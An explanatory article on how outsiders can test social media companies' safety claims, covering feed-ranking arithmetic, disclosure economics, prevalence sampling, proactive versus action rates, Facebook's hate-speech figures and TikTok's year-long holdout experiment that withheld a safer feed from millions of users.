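# Can companies' claims of safer algorithms be trusted? How outsiders check them

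## What companies claim and why outsiders struggle to check it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X all depend on one. The companies that run these platforms regularly announce that people now see less harmful material or that a new setting protects teenagers, and AI developers make similar announcements when they release a new model. Parents, advertisers, regulators and researchers struggle to judge these claims because the company making the claim usually also holds the data needed to check it.

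### How a feed ranks posts and where safety systems act

When someone opens an app, the recommender system first gathers candidates: posts from accounts the person follows, and posts that similar users responded to. It then has to put them in order. Comparing whole orderings is hopeless, since even 100 posts can stand in more than 10^157 different orders, so the system gives each post a score of its own and sorts by score. To get the score, it estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

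score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A calm post with a 12% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13. An inflammatory post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so it ranks higher. A high weight on replies can therefore promote inflammatory posts even if nobody at the company intended it.

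In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls the prediction of engagement (measured activity such as watching, liking, replying and returning) the core of the algorithm. After Twitter, now X, published its code in March 2023, his *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) described the algorithm as a standard example of what most major platforms use. Laura Edelson and her co-authors explain in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that companies tune their feeds for longer sessions, more engagement and more return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers.

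Safety systems intervene at several points in this process. Removal takes a post out of the pool, so it never gets a score. Demotion leaves the post up but lowers its ranking or keeps it out of recommendations. If the company in the example halves the inflammatory post's score from 0.15 to 0.075, that post ranks below the calm one. The company can also restrict accounts, for example by closing the account of someone who breaks the rules, or by limiting what a 14-year-old's account can receive and which adults can message it. Most of these measures rely on a classifier, a program that sorts posts or comments into categories such as "violent" or "acceptable". They can only act on what the classifier or a user's report has flagged.

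Anyone with a link to a post can see when it is gone. But a demoted post stays up, and nobody can tell where it would otherwise have ranked without the company's data.

### Four kinds of claim and three questions to ask of them

The simplest kind of claim is that a rate fell. In 2019, YouTube announced a 70% cut in the time Americans spent watching borderline content that reached them through recommendations. YouTube calls content borderline when it comes close to breaking the site's rules without breaking them.

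Other claims concern a safety feature, meaning a setting, filter or restriction that a company says protects users. The company claims that the feature exists and works. For example, Instagram wrote that its Teen Accounts automatically show less sensitive content in search results and recommendations (company text collected for *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2026). A claim about a user control is slightly different, because the company promises that the feed will change once the user does something. TikTok, for instance, has described a filter in which parents enter keywords, in addition to its automatic system for mature themes.

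The newest kind of claim is that an AI model behaves better than the last one. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that in its internal evaluations the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

All of these raise the same three questions:

1. Is the statement literally true?
2. Does it measure the harm that people care about?
3. Did the announced change cause the improvement?

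Suppose a platform introduces a filter and reports a few months later that views of self-harm videos have halved. The company's own logs would show whether the statement is literally true, but not whether the harm has halved. The remaining views may all come from a small group of teenagers who see such videos every day, or the logs may count only videos that the classifier recognises, while uploaders have learned to disguise the rest. Views might also have halved without the filter, because a trend passed or a news story faded. To find out, the company needs a holdout group of users whom it deliberately keeps on the old version, so that it can compare them with everyone else over the same months. A claim can be right about the number of views, the harm or the cause and still be wrong about the other two, and each usually needs separate evidence.

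### What the companies' own announcements contain

Ma and colleagues examined how well public announcements answer such questions. They studied what YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta (for Instagram and Facebook) told the public about young people's safety between 2019 and 2024. They began with 1,952 press releases and 376 posts from help and safety centres, and kept the 271 that dealt with young people, online safety and a concrete technical feature. Links in those texts led to 81 more, for a total of 352.

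Two coders pulled out the passages that described a safety feature and recorded what the feature was, which ages it covered and who controlled it. They identified 30 kinds of feature and sorted them by the part of the app each one affects. Of all mentions, 30.7% concerned what young people see. Only 3.1% concerned who can get onto the platform, and most of those were about age checks. These shares measure what the companies chose to talk about, which may differ a good deal from where they put their effort.

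One coder then reread the passages, looking for problems in how the companies explained themselves, and discussed the results with the other coder. They identified three problem practices.

The announcements often left it unclear whether a feature was available. Meta described its Nudity Protection feature for messages as "rolling out globally", and later noted that it "may not be available in your location right now". Words such as "testing" and "planning" also left availability unclear. To find out whether a child's phone had the feature, a parent would have had to try it, which is hard with a feature that runs in the background.

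Companies' explanations of how features work were also thin or inconsistent. In 2021 TikTok wrote that accounts were private by default for users aged 13 to 15. It later wrote that this applied to everyone under 18, without mentioning any change. Meta explained "potentially suspicious behavior" by adults only through examples, such as having recently been blocked or reported by a young person. TikTok also described a Restricted Mode, a Content Levels system, a keyword filter and maturity scores without making clear how they relate to each other.

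The practice that matters most for trust is announcing features without evidence that they reduce the risk. YouTube announced that a new classifier would detect and remove "2X more" predatory comments, but gave no baseline. The new classifier might catch 4 of every 100 such comments where the old one caught 2, or 90 where the old one caught 45. Strictly speaking, "2X more" could even mean three times as many. A count of removals also doesn't measure how many predatory comments children still receive, which is what parents worry about. And if removals did double after the launch, the classifier might have improved, or more predators might have been commenting.

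The study by Ma and colleagues has limitations. They looked only for problem practices, and their method identifies patterns without measuring how common each one is. They left out the reports that companies write for regulators, which may contain better evidence, and they did not test whether any feature works. Two of them are also expert witnesses for plaintiffs suing some of these companies. Still, the quotations come from public texts, so anyone can check whether a company's claim lacks a baseline.

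### Why silence ought to count as bad news

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies should do better than this even without a law to force them. The argument comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981).

Five hypothetical platforms have each measured how many of every 1,000 views go to harmful material, and the results are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Publishing a figure is free, and anyone can check it, so a false one would be caught. Advertisers know that every platform has measured, know the range of results, and pay a platform more if they believe its figure is lower. Before any platform publishes, advertisers assume each platform's figure is the average, 30.

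| Platforms still silent | What advertisers assume about a silent platform | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 40, 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | nobody |

The two best platforms publish because they are better than the average. The average among the rest is then worse, so the platform with 30 also gains by publishing, because outsiders would otherwise assume it has 40. The platform with 40 then publishes for the same reason. Only the worst platform has no reason to publish, and by then outsiders can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

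The same reasoning applies to vague claims. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxes of apples cannot lie about the contents but can choose what to put on the label. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By that logic, a company that reports a fall of "at least 20%" has achieved exactly 20%, and a company that announces a safety feature without a figure for its effect has no favourable figure to report.

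Milgrom studied a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them, and reached the same result. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favourable fact reported. A platform that tracks hundreds of measures but has room for only three in a blog post is closer to this second case.

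Real people are less suspicious than the buyers in these models. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of the game in a laboratory. Players who held the information disclosed it if it was favourable and otherwise withheld it. Many of the players who had to guess what was withheld were not sceptical enough, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Social media users rarely get such feedback. For example, a parent does not find out what the feed would have contained without the filter.

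### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling also depends on conditions that seldom hold for recommender systems, such as outsiders knowing what the company has measured. Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left open what happens when the buyer cannot.

The unravelling stops partway if some platforms have never measured. Suppose there are ten platforms. Five have measured and found 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, as before. The other five have never measured, and their true figures also average 30. Advertisers cannot tell which platforms have measured. If the platforms with 10, 20 and 30 publish, the seven silent platforms average (5 × 30 + 40 + 50) ÷ 7, or about 34, and advertisers will assume that figure for each of them. The platforms with 40 and 50 would look worse if they published, so they stay quiet.

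Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings, and later work built on his answer. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, proved that full disclosure is never a stable outcome when the audience is unsure whether the sender knows anything. In their analysis, a manager who wants the highest possible share price withholds very bad news and releases moderately bad news, much as the platform with 30 does here. Outsiders normally have this kind of doubt about platforms. When a company launches a screen-time reminder and publishes no results, for example, they do not know whether it never ran an experiment or ran one and found that the reminder did nothing.

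The other condition is that outsiders can check the claim. In Grossman's examples, a buyer can weigh a diamond, but a third party cannot test a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" because it is unclear what "best" means. Many safety claims have the same problem, including any promise of "less sensitive content" from a company that does not define "sensitive".

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when a better-informed party can say anything without penalty. It can still convey some information, but only in broad categories. Suppose a platform's true safety score is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The public wants to know the true score, but the company wants the public to believe it is 10 points higher. If the public took exact scores at face value, every company would add 10 points, so exact scores could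 not remain believable.

Companies have no reason to lie when they can report only two grades. If "poor" means a score below 30 out of 100 and "good" means a score above 30, the public will treat "poor" as 15 and "good" as 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with a true score of 30 would like the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from both midpoints, so it does not care which word it uses. Every company below 30 does better with "poor", and every company above 30 does better with "good". But the public learns very little, because a platform that scores 35 and one that scores 95 both report "good".

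How much the public can learn from a company's announcements depends on how far the company's interests differ from the public's. If the company wants the public to believe a score only 2 points too high, the same arithmetic allows its announcements to distinguish up to five grades. If the gap is 25 points or more, they carry no information.

Most safety claims fall between those that are easy to verify, like a diamond's weight, and those a company can make up without consequence, since a company that lies runs some risk of getting caught. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analysed this middle ground by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In this model, almost all companies exaggerate. The audience expects this and discounts every claim, so a company that reported its true figure would look worse than it is. Companies exaggerate less as the penalty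 for lying increases, which is a good argument for auditing claims and punishing false ones. Even so, some of the companies at the top of the scale will make the same highest claims, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

### What pushes companies towards accuracy, and what pushes the other way

Large technology companies have real reasons not to lie. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that deceives consumers. Hummel and colleagues point out that a firm may also face penalties under the anti-fraud provisions of federal securities law if it does not make its forecasts to investors in good faith. Advertisers do not want their brands next to abuse, and they can move their budgets if they find that a platform has misled them. A company also risks its reputation, because people may not believe next year's safety announcement if this year's turns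 out to be false.

But the same audiences also reward flattering claims. Good safety news reassures advertisers and parents, and it gives lawmakers one less reason to act. Real improvements may cost money. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compares feeds with cars and notes that the safest choices are not always the most profitable. If demoting harmful posts keeps them out of the feed but people then spend less time in the app, the company loses advertising revenue, whereas an announcement costs almost nothing. Ma and colleagues draw a parallel with tobacco companies, which used words like "light" to make their products seem less dangerous.

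Legal liability can also discourage candour. A specific number is much easier to prove false than a vague sentence, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to remove the number. Ma and colleagues see a similar tension in the announcements they studied, between the need to claim that features work and the wish to avoid both evaluation and lawsuits. On this reading, some of the vagueness is to be expected from companies that take the law seriously.

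Companies also have a fair reason not to publish the rules a classifier follows, because doing so would help people get around it, including adults who use these platforms to groom children. This is a much weaker reason for not publishing how many predatory comments the old classifier missed.

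## How companies' own safety figures are made

A company can count the posts it removes but not the rule-breaking posts it misses, because it hasn't identified them. Several large platforms therefore estimate prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. Reviewers check a sample of what users saw against the rules, and the company uses the results to calculate a percentage for the whole platform.

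Facebook (2019) compared the method to air-quality monitoring, in which regulators test air samples to find out how much of the air is nitrogen dioxide. Prevalence counts views because a post that a million people see can do far more harm than one nobody sees. It also covers every reason a bad post reaches people, whether the company finds it too late, takes too long to review it, wrongly leaves it up after review, or never notices it.

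### From a sample of views to a percentage

The formula is simple:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content ÷ views of all content

The company's logs record how many views each post gets, but not whether the post breaks the rules. So the company draws views at random, which makes a post with a million views a million times as likely to come up as a post with one. Reviewers then label each sampled post. Meta wrote in its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, which covers the last quarter of 2021, that at least two people label every sample and a third settles any disagreement.

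Rule-breaking content is so rare that reviewers of a plain random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. Companies therefore sample more heavily from content that a classifier scores as risky, and correct for this afterwards. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, illustrated the correction with invented figures for one day. (Violative view rate is YouTube's name for prevalence.)

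| Risk score | Share of all views | Rule-breaking share within the group | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

Among these 4,000 views, reviewers would on average find about 24 that break the rules, or 0.6%. That is three times too high, because risky videos make up much more of the sample than of what people watch. The remedy is to multiply each group's rate by the group's share of all views:

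(0.80 × 0.05%) + (0.10 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 1%) + (0.01 × 5%) + (0.04 × 0.25%) = 0.20%

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, describe a similar system there in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). With the same number of labels, the system found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Pinterest has run it daily for over a year but keeps the prevalence levels confidential.

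### How much of a change could be chance

Suppose reviewers check a simple random sample of 10,000 views and find 5 violations. The best estimate of prevalence is 0.05%, but another sample of the same size might easily contain 3 violations or 9. The usual measure of this uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval, runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%.

If the company had found 10 violations in the previous quarter, it could now announce that prevalence had halved. But even if the true rate had not changed, a split at least as uneven as 10 and 5 would occur about 30% of the time.

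Larger samples solve this problem. YouTube checks hundreds of thousands of views each quarter, and Barnett reports a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points on a rate of 0.18%. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that it can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. A large platform can achieve this precision, so a safety announcement that gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error deserves some suspicion.

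### When the rules or the reviewers change

No sample is large enough to correct for reviewers who make mistakes. The rate that a company measures has two parts:

measured rate = (share of violations that reviewers recognise × true rate) + (share of harmless views that they wrongly flag × the rest)

If the true rate is 5 violating views per 10,000, reviewers who recognise 80% of violations and wrongly flag 1 in every 10,000 harmless views will measure 4 + 1 = 5 per 10,000. Suppose the company then retrains them, and they recognise 90% of violations but also become stricter, wrongly flagging 2 in every 10,000 harmless views. The measured rate rises by 30%, to 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 per 10,000, even though users see the same content as before.

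Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in what people post about moved Pinterest's daily figures more than sampling error did. They write that more labels alone do not help in such cases.

A change of rules has the same effect. Google's *Transparency Report* says the violative view rate will rise if YouTube's guidelines expand to cover a new type of content. Loosening the rules lowers the figure. If 10 in every 10,000 views break the rules and the company then permits the kind of post behind 4 of them, prevalence immediately falls by 40%. A company can keep its figures comparable by relabelling old samples under the new rules, as Pinterest sometimes does.

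### YouTube's figure and Facebook's

YouTube's first published rate, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16–0.18%. Facebook had just put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10–0.11%. The lower figure doesn't show that Facebook is safer, because YouTube's rate covers all its rules except those on spam, while Facebook publishes a separate figure for each policy.

YouTube also said in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that the rate had fallen by more than 70% since the same quarter of 2017, largely because of its investment in machine learning. The separate 70% cut that YouTube announced in 2019 concerned borderline content, which is never counted in the violative view rate, however much of it YouTube recommends.

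Google paid Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the method. He called it "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and his calculations support that judgment of the sampling. But he had no access to YouTube's data or code, and he did not evaluate how well the reviewers label videos. His conclusion also misstates the rate as about 0.01%. His table gives it as 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

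### Proactive rate and action rate

Companies also publish the proactive rate, a percentage that sounds much more impressive. It is the share of the content a company acted on that the company found before a user reported it. People easily confuse it with the action rate, the share of all rule-breaking content that the company acted on.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 hateful posts. The company acts on 50 of them, 47 that it found itself and 3 that users reported.

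- Proactive rate: 47 ÷ 50 = 94%
- Action rate: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

If the platform had 10,000 hateful posts and the company still acted on the same 50, the action rate would drop to 0.5%, but the proactive rate would stay at 94%. The company can even raise its proactive rate by ignoring user reports. If it ignores two of the three, it acts on 48 posts, and its proactive rate rises to 98% (47 ÷ 48).

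Facebook seems to have done something like this. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries part of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that around 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to internal documents, this made the company's AI look more successful in its public statistics than it was. The counting rules also add to the AI's apparent success. If a user reports a whole page and Meta then finds a rule-breaking post on it, Meta counts that post as one it found proactively.

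YouTube also blurred the distinction when it wrote in its 2020 figures that automated flagging detects "94% of all violative content on YouTube". The number comes from a report on how YouTube first found the videos it removed, so it is almost certainly a share of removed videos.

### The 2021 dispute over hate speech

A public argument in October 2021 centred on these two rates. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (as Meta was then called), had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers used them to accuse the company of misleading investors, in complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

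Facebook's public figures were all proactive rates. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited 94% to Congress in 2020. That November, in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Kantor (2020) gave about 95% and correctly described it as a share of the hate speech Facebook had removed. By October 2021 the figure was over 97%.

The internal estimates were action rates. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes one document that put the share of hate speech the company acted on at about 2%, and another that put deletions at "less than 5%" and described that figure as optimistic. In the Wall Street Journal's more exact account, a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021 another team estimated 3–5%, and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

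Both sets of numbers can be true at once. Rochefort and Rogoff of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on their human rights policies, called the statements "not technically contradictory" but part of a long-standing strategy to obscure. They also wrongly described the 95% as the share of posts identified as hate speech that Facebook removes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* made a similar mistake with Zuckerberg's 94%. If people who follow these companies professionally misread the proactive rate, parents and advertisers probably will too.

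Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president of integrity, the department that enforces its rules, replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He argued that critics were looking at the wrong measure, because Facebook also demotes posts when it is not confident enough to remove them. He said the measure that mattered was prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". In November 2020, before the leak, AdExchanger had already quoted him calling prevalence the most important metric.

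Rosen had a point, because a platform can miss 95% of its hate speech and still have very low prevalence. If the 1,000 hateful posts in the example are among 2 million posts that all get the same number of views, the 950 that stay up account for just under 0.05% of views. But Rosen gave no action rate of his own to compare with the leaked ones.

His evidence that Facebook had caused the drop was also weak. On Twitter he credited the company's efforts with the "vast majority" of it, and in his longer post he credited its AI systems with "a significant portion". He mentioned no holdout group. The three quarters began just before the 2020 US presidential election, so hate speech might have declined somewhat afterwards even without Facebook's efforts.

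### From views to people

Facebook's first prevalence figure for hate speech counted views, and a small share of views can reach a lot of people. But Axios reported it under the headline *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020).

If everyone views 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week, and exposure is even, the later rate of 5 per 10,000 gives each person about a 35% chance of seeing no hate speech all week (0.9995 to the power of 2,100). About 65% of users would see at least one such post.

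The Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against hate, estimated that Facebook users see over half a trillion hateful posts a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). This agrees with Facebook's figure of 0.1% if users view about 500 trillion posts a year, although Fortune, which published the article, presented the estimate as a rebuttal.

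Exposure is probably uneven, because a recommender system shows people more of what they respond to. The table keeps prevalence at 0.05% and changes only who sees the hateful posts.

| Who sees the hateful posts | Users who see at least one in a week | Weekly number for the most exposed users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 65% | about 1 |
| 1% of users get half of them | 42% | about 53 |
| 5% of users get all of them | 5% | 21 |

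When exposure is uneven, fewer people see any hate speech, but some of them see it many times a day. Prevalence is the same in all three rows, so a company or regulator can't use it to work out which row describes the platform.

Dobi and colleagues propose a measure that would help, called user reach, which is the share of daily users who saw at least one violation, but they leave the details to future work. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* said that outside experts had found the company's method sound but recommended adding measures like those used for crime, where the authorities also count victims. Meta has since asked users about their bad experiences in an internal survey, which the next section covers.

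### What EY checked

In August 2020, Sarang (2020) promised in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that outside auditors would check Facebook's figures, because "no company should grade its own homework". Facebook chose the accounting firm EY, which examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and reported in May 2022.

EY checked whether Meta had suitable internal controls and had calculated its figures according to its own stated criteria. Sarang reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that the auditors inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff, with full access to the data they needed. As one control, Meta computes each figure at least twice, by separate routes, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. EY concluded that the figures were "fairly stated, in all material respects". The figures included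 a hate speech prevalence of 0.02–0.03% on Facebook and a proactive rate of 95.9%.

But EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how Meta identifies, labels and acts on content, and it did not examine the description of how Meta samples and labels content. If reviewers had missed half the hate speech in the samples, Meta could have done the calculation correctly and still published half the true figure. EY also warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring can produce "materially different" results. Its opinion is therefore good evidence that Meta calculated its figures correctly, but almost no evidence of how much hate speech people saw.

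The assessment appears to have been a one-off. The update log on Sarang's original announcement ends in May 2022, and Meta's summaries of its 2025 and 2026 reports do not mention another assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits, but those are separate.

### Meta's figures since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes in enforcing its rules. Its reports since then have emphasised wrongful removals. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, but its summary gave no baseline. A company can achieve such a cut just by removing less. If 10% of removals are wrong, reducing removals from 1,000 posts to 250 reduces mistakes from 100 to 25. Social Media Today noted that Meta was taking less action on hateful content.

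Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) added a more useful figure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content produced, which makes them look much rarer. By mid-2026 precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision does not measure how many posts Meta misses.

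Meta says prevalence has stayed steady in most areas throughout. The exceptions below come from the two 2025 reports and from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | Graphic violence up on Facebook | Better training for labellers |
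| Q2 2025 | Nudity up on Instagram | Better measurement; no real increase in views |
| Q2 2025 | Graphic violence up on Facebook | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and graphic violence up on both apps; bullying up on Facebook | Largely reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | Nudity up on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | Graphic violence down on Facebook, from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
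| Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Nudity down on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | AI language models that closed enforcement gaps |
| Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Graphic violence up by 0.05 percentage points on both apps | Real-world events |

Meta attributes both falls to its own technology and most of the rises to measurement. To its credit, it admits that its push to reduce mistakes let more graphic violence through in 2025. Its other explanations may also be correct, but to check them, outsiders would need to see old samples relabelled by the retrained reviewers, which Meta's summaries don't include.

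The explanations also cast doubt on older figures. If better-trained reviewers find more violations in the same material, the earlier figures were too low, at least by today's standard. The prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook was 0.03–0.04% in the quarter that EY examined. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, about six times as high, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that increase came from users seeing more graphic violence.

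Comparisons may soon get harder because Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. In the following report, Meta credited AI models with the fall in nudity on Facebook, but did not mention in the summary whether the measurement had changed too. An AI labeller could miss the same posts as the AI that enforces the rules. Those posts would stay up and also be counted as harmless. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling model separate from its enforcement models.

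Meta still publishes figures on hate speech, which it now calls "hateful conduct", in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The report still has sections for prevalence, content acted on, proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. Since the start of 2026 Meta has published it twice a year instead of every quarter, which it says fits better with regulatory deadlines, but it still breaks the data down by quarter.

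Meta gives no prevalence figure for misinformation. When a committee of British MPs asked for one, Meta (2026) replied that it could not provide it in the same way as for content that breaks its rules. It instead cited the 1.1 billion fake accounts it had acted on in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9% of which it found proactively. The number of fake accounts removed had fallen from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, while the proactive rate never dropped below 99%.

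## What leaked and court-disclosed documents show

Most of the figures discussed so far came from the companies. The exception was the documents Frances Haugen copied from Facebook, which included staff estimates of how little hate speech the company acted on. Only internal documents let outsiders compare a company's public claims with what its staff knew at the time. Many now come from lawsuits, because a platform sued by a state or a family has to hand over records. Some of those records reach the public through a complaint, a trial or a reporter.

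### TikTok's safer feed and the users who did not get it

In the summer of 2021, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that TikTok could work out a new user's interests in under two hours and then show that person an increasingly narrow range of videos. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that employees had already warned in a 2020 presentation that the app could serve potentially harmful content "expeditiously". In one internal test, an employee followed several accounts about pain and sadness and within 20 minutes was in a "negative" filter bubble, a feed dominated by one kind of video.

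TikTok responded publicly on 16 December 2021 with *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021). The company said it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. In a passage quoted in Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026), it explained that one such video may be fine, but that such videos can be "problematic if viewed in clusters".

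In March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety, TikTok wrote a 14-page internal report on the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. The report later came up in litigation and is under court seal, but Bloomberg disclosed its contents in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, TikTok had kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version of the feed in a test that ran for up to a year.

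TikTok put Nasca's account in that group at random on 25 January 2022. TikTok wrote that the protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". Nasca died by suicide in February 2022. In his last two weeks he watched 7,563 videos, about 540 a day. TikTok found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break its rules, and that almost 10% did break them.

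TikTok also wrote in the report that the size of the group reflected "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people who use the app each day, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). So TikTok wanted to know, among other things, whether people would use the app less if the feed was safer.

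### Why a safety change needs a holdout group

A holdout group, made up of users who stay on the old version, is the best way to find out whether a change like this works. The company has to assign users at random so that the two groups differ only by chance in age, mood and taste. Suppose that 4% of users get a cluster of harmful videos in the week before the launch, and 3% of those on the new feed do a month later. If the rate in the holdout group has also dropped, to 3.4%, the new feed accounts for only 0.4 percentage points of the fall. Without such a comparison, TikTok could have published the fall from 4% to 3% and claimed credit for all of it.

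The case against TikTok therefore rests on how it ran the test. A former leader in its trust and safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common in the industry, but he thought this one had too large a control group and should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide. He was at TikTok at the time but had not known about the experiment. TikTok did not address those points directly.

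Some arithmetic supports him on the group size. The table shows the precision of estimates from groups of different sizes, assuming 150 million US users and two invented rates. In a given week, 3% of users get a harmful cluster, and on a given day, 60% open the app.

| Users held back | Share of US users | Margin of error on the 3% rate | Margin of error on the 60% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.1% | ±0.09 points | ±0.25 points |
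| 1.5 million | 1% | ±0.03 points | ±0.08 points |
| 15 million | 10% | ±0.009 points | ±0.025 points |

To test whether the feed had become safer, TikTok could have held back about one hundredth as many people as it did. If the safer feed cut harmful clusters from 3% to 2.5%, a group of 150,000 would be ample to detect it. A much larger group helps a company detect a tiny loss of daily use, such as 0.1 points, which would be 150,000 people a day. It also has other uses, such as studying rare harms or small groups of vulnerable users.

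TikTok itself reached a similar view. The March 2023 report recommended a seven-day test with a control group of under 1%. According to the report, even a 1% group would leave "at least 1.8 million US users" without the update, which implies a larger user base than the 15 million figure does. A week is long enough to see whether clusters become rarer, but probably too short to see whether teenagers' habits or moods change. A company could reduce the risk of a longer test by leaving minors out and stopping as soon as the new version proves safer.

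### What the announcement left out

TikTok's 2021 announcement was literally true. It described tests, in which some people usually don't get the new version. But TikTok did not disclose that it would withhold the protection from about 10% of its US users, as US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company on 19 August 2026. A parent who read the announcement could not have known that a child might spend months in the control group, or that TikTok would also judge the change by its effect on engagement.

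The senators concede in their letter that "testing for effectiveness is common practice". They object mainly to the focus on engagement and the inclusion of minors. They sent 13 questions, with a deadline of 1 September. The ninth matters most for judging TikTok's original claim, because in it they request the complete results, including any difference between the two groups in exposure to harmful clusters. The published findings about Nasca's account cannot replace that comparison, because they describe one user's feed on the old version and don't show how much better it would have been on the new one.

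TikTok did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter. It had told Bloomberg earlier that the test was routine and that it had since refined its testing. At the end of August, it also pulled out of a congressional roundtable on national security. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said TikTok had explained that it couldn't answer questions on child safety in light of Meta's settlement with the states (Levine, 2026, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*).

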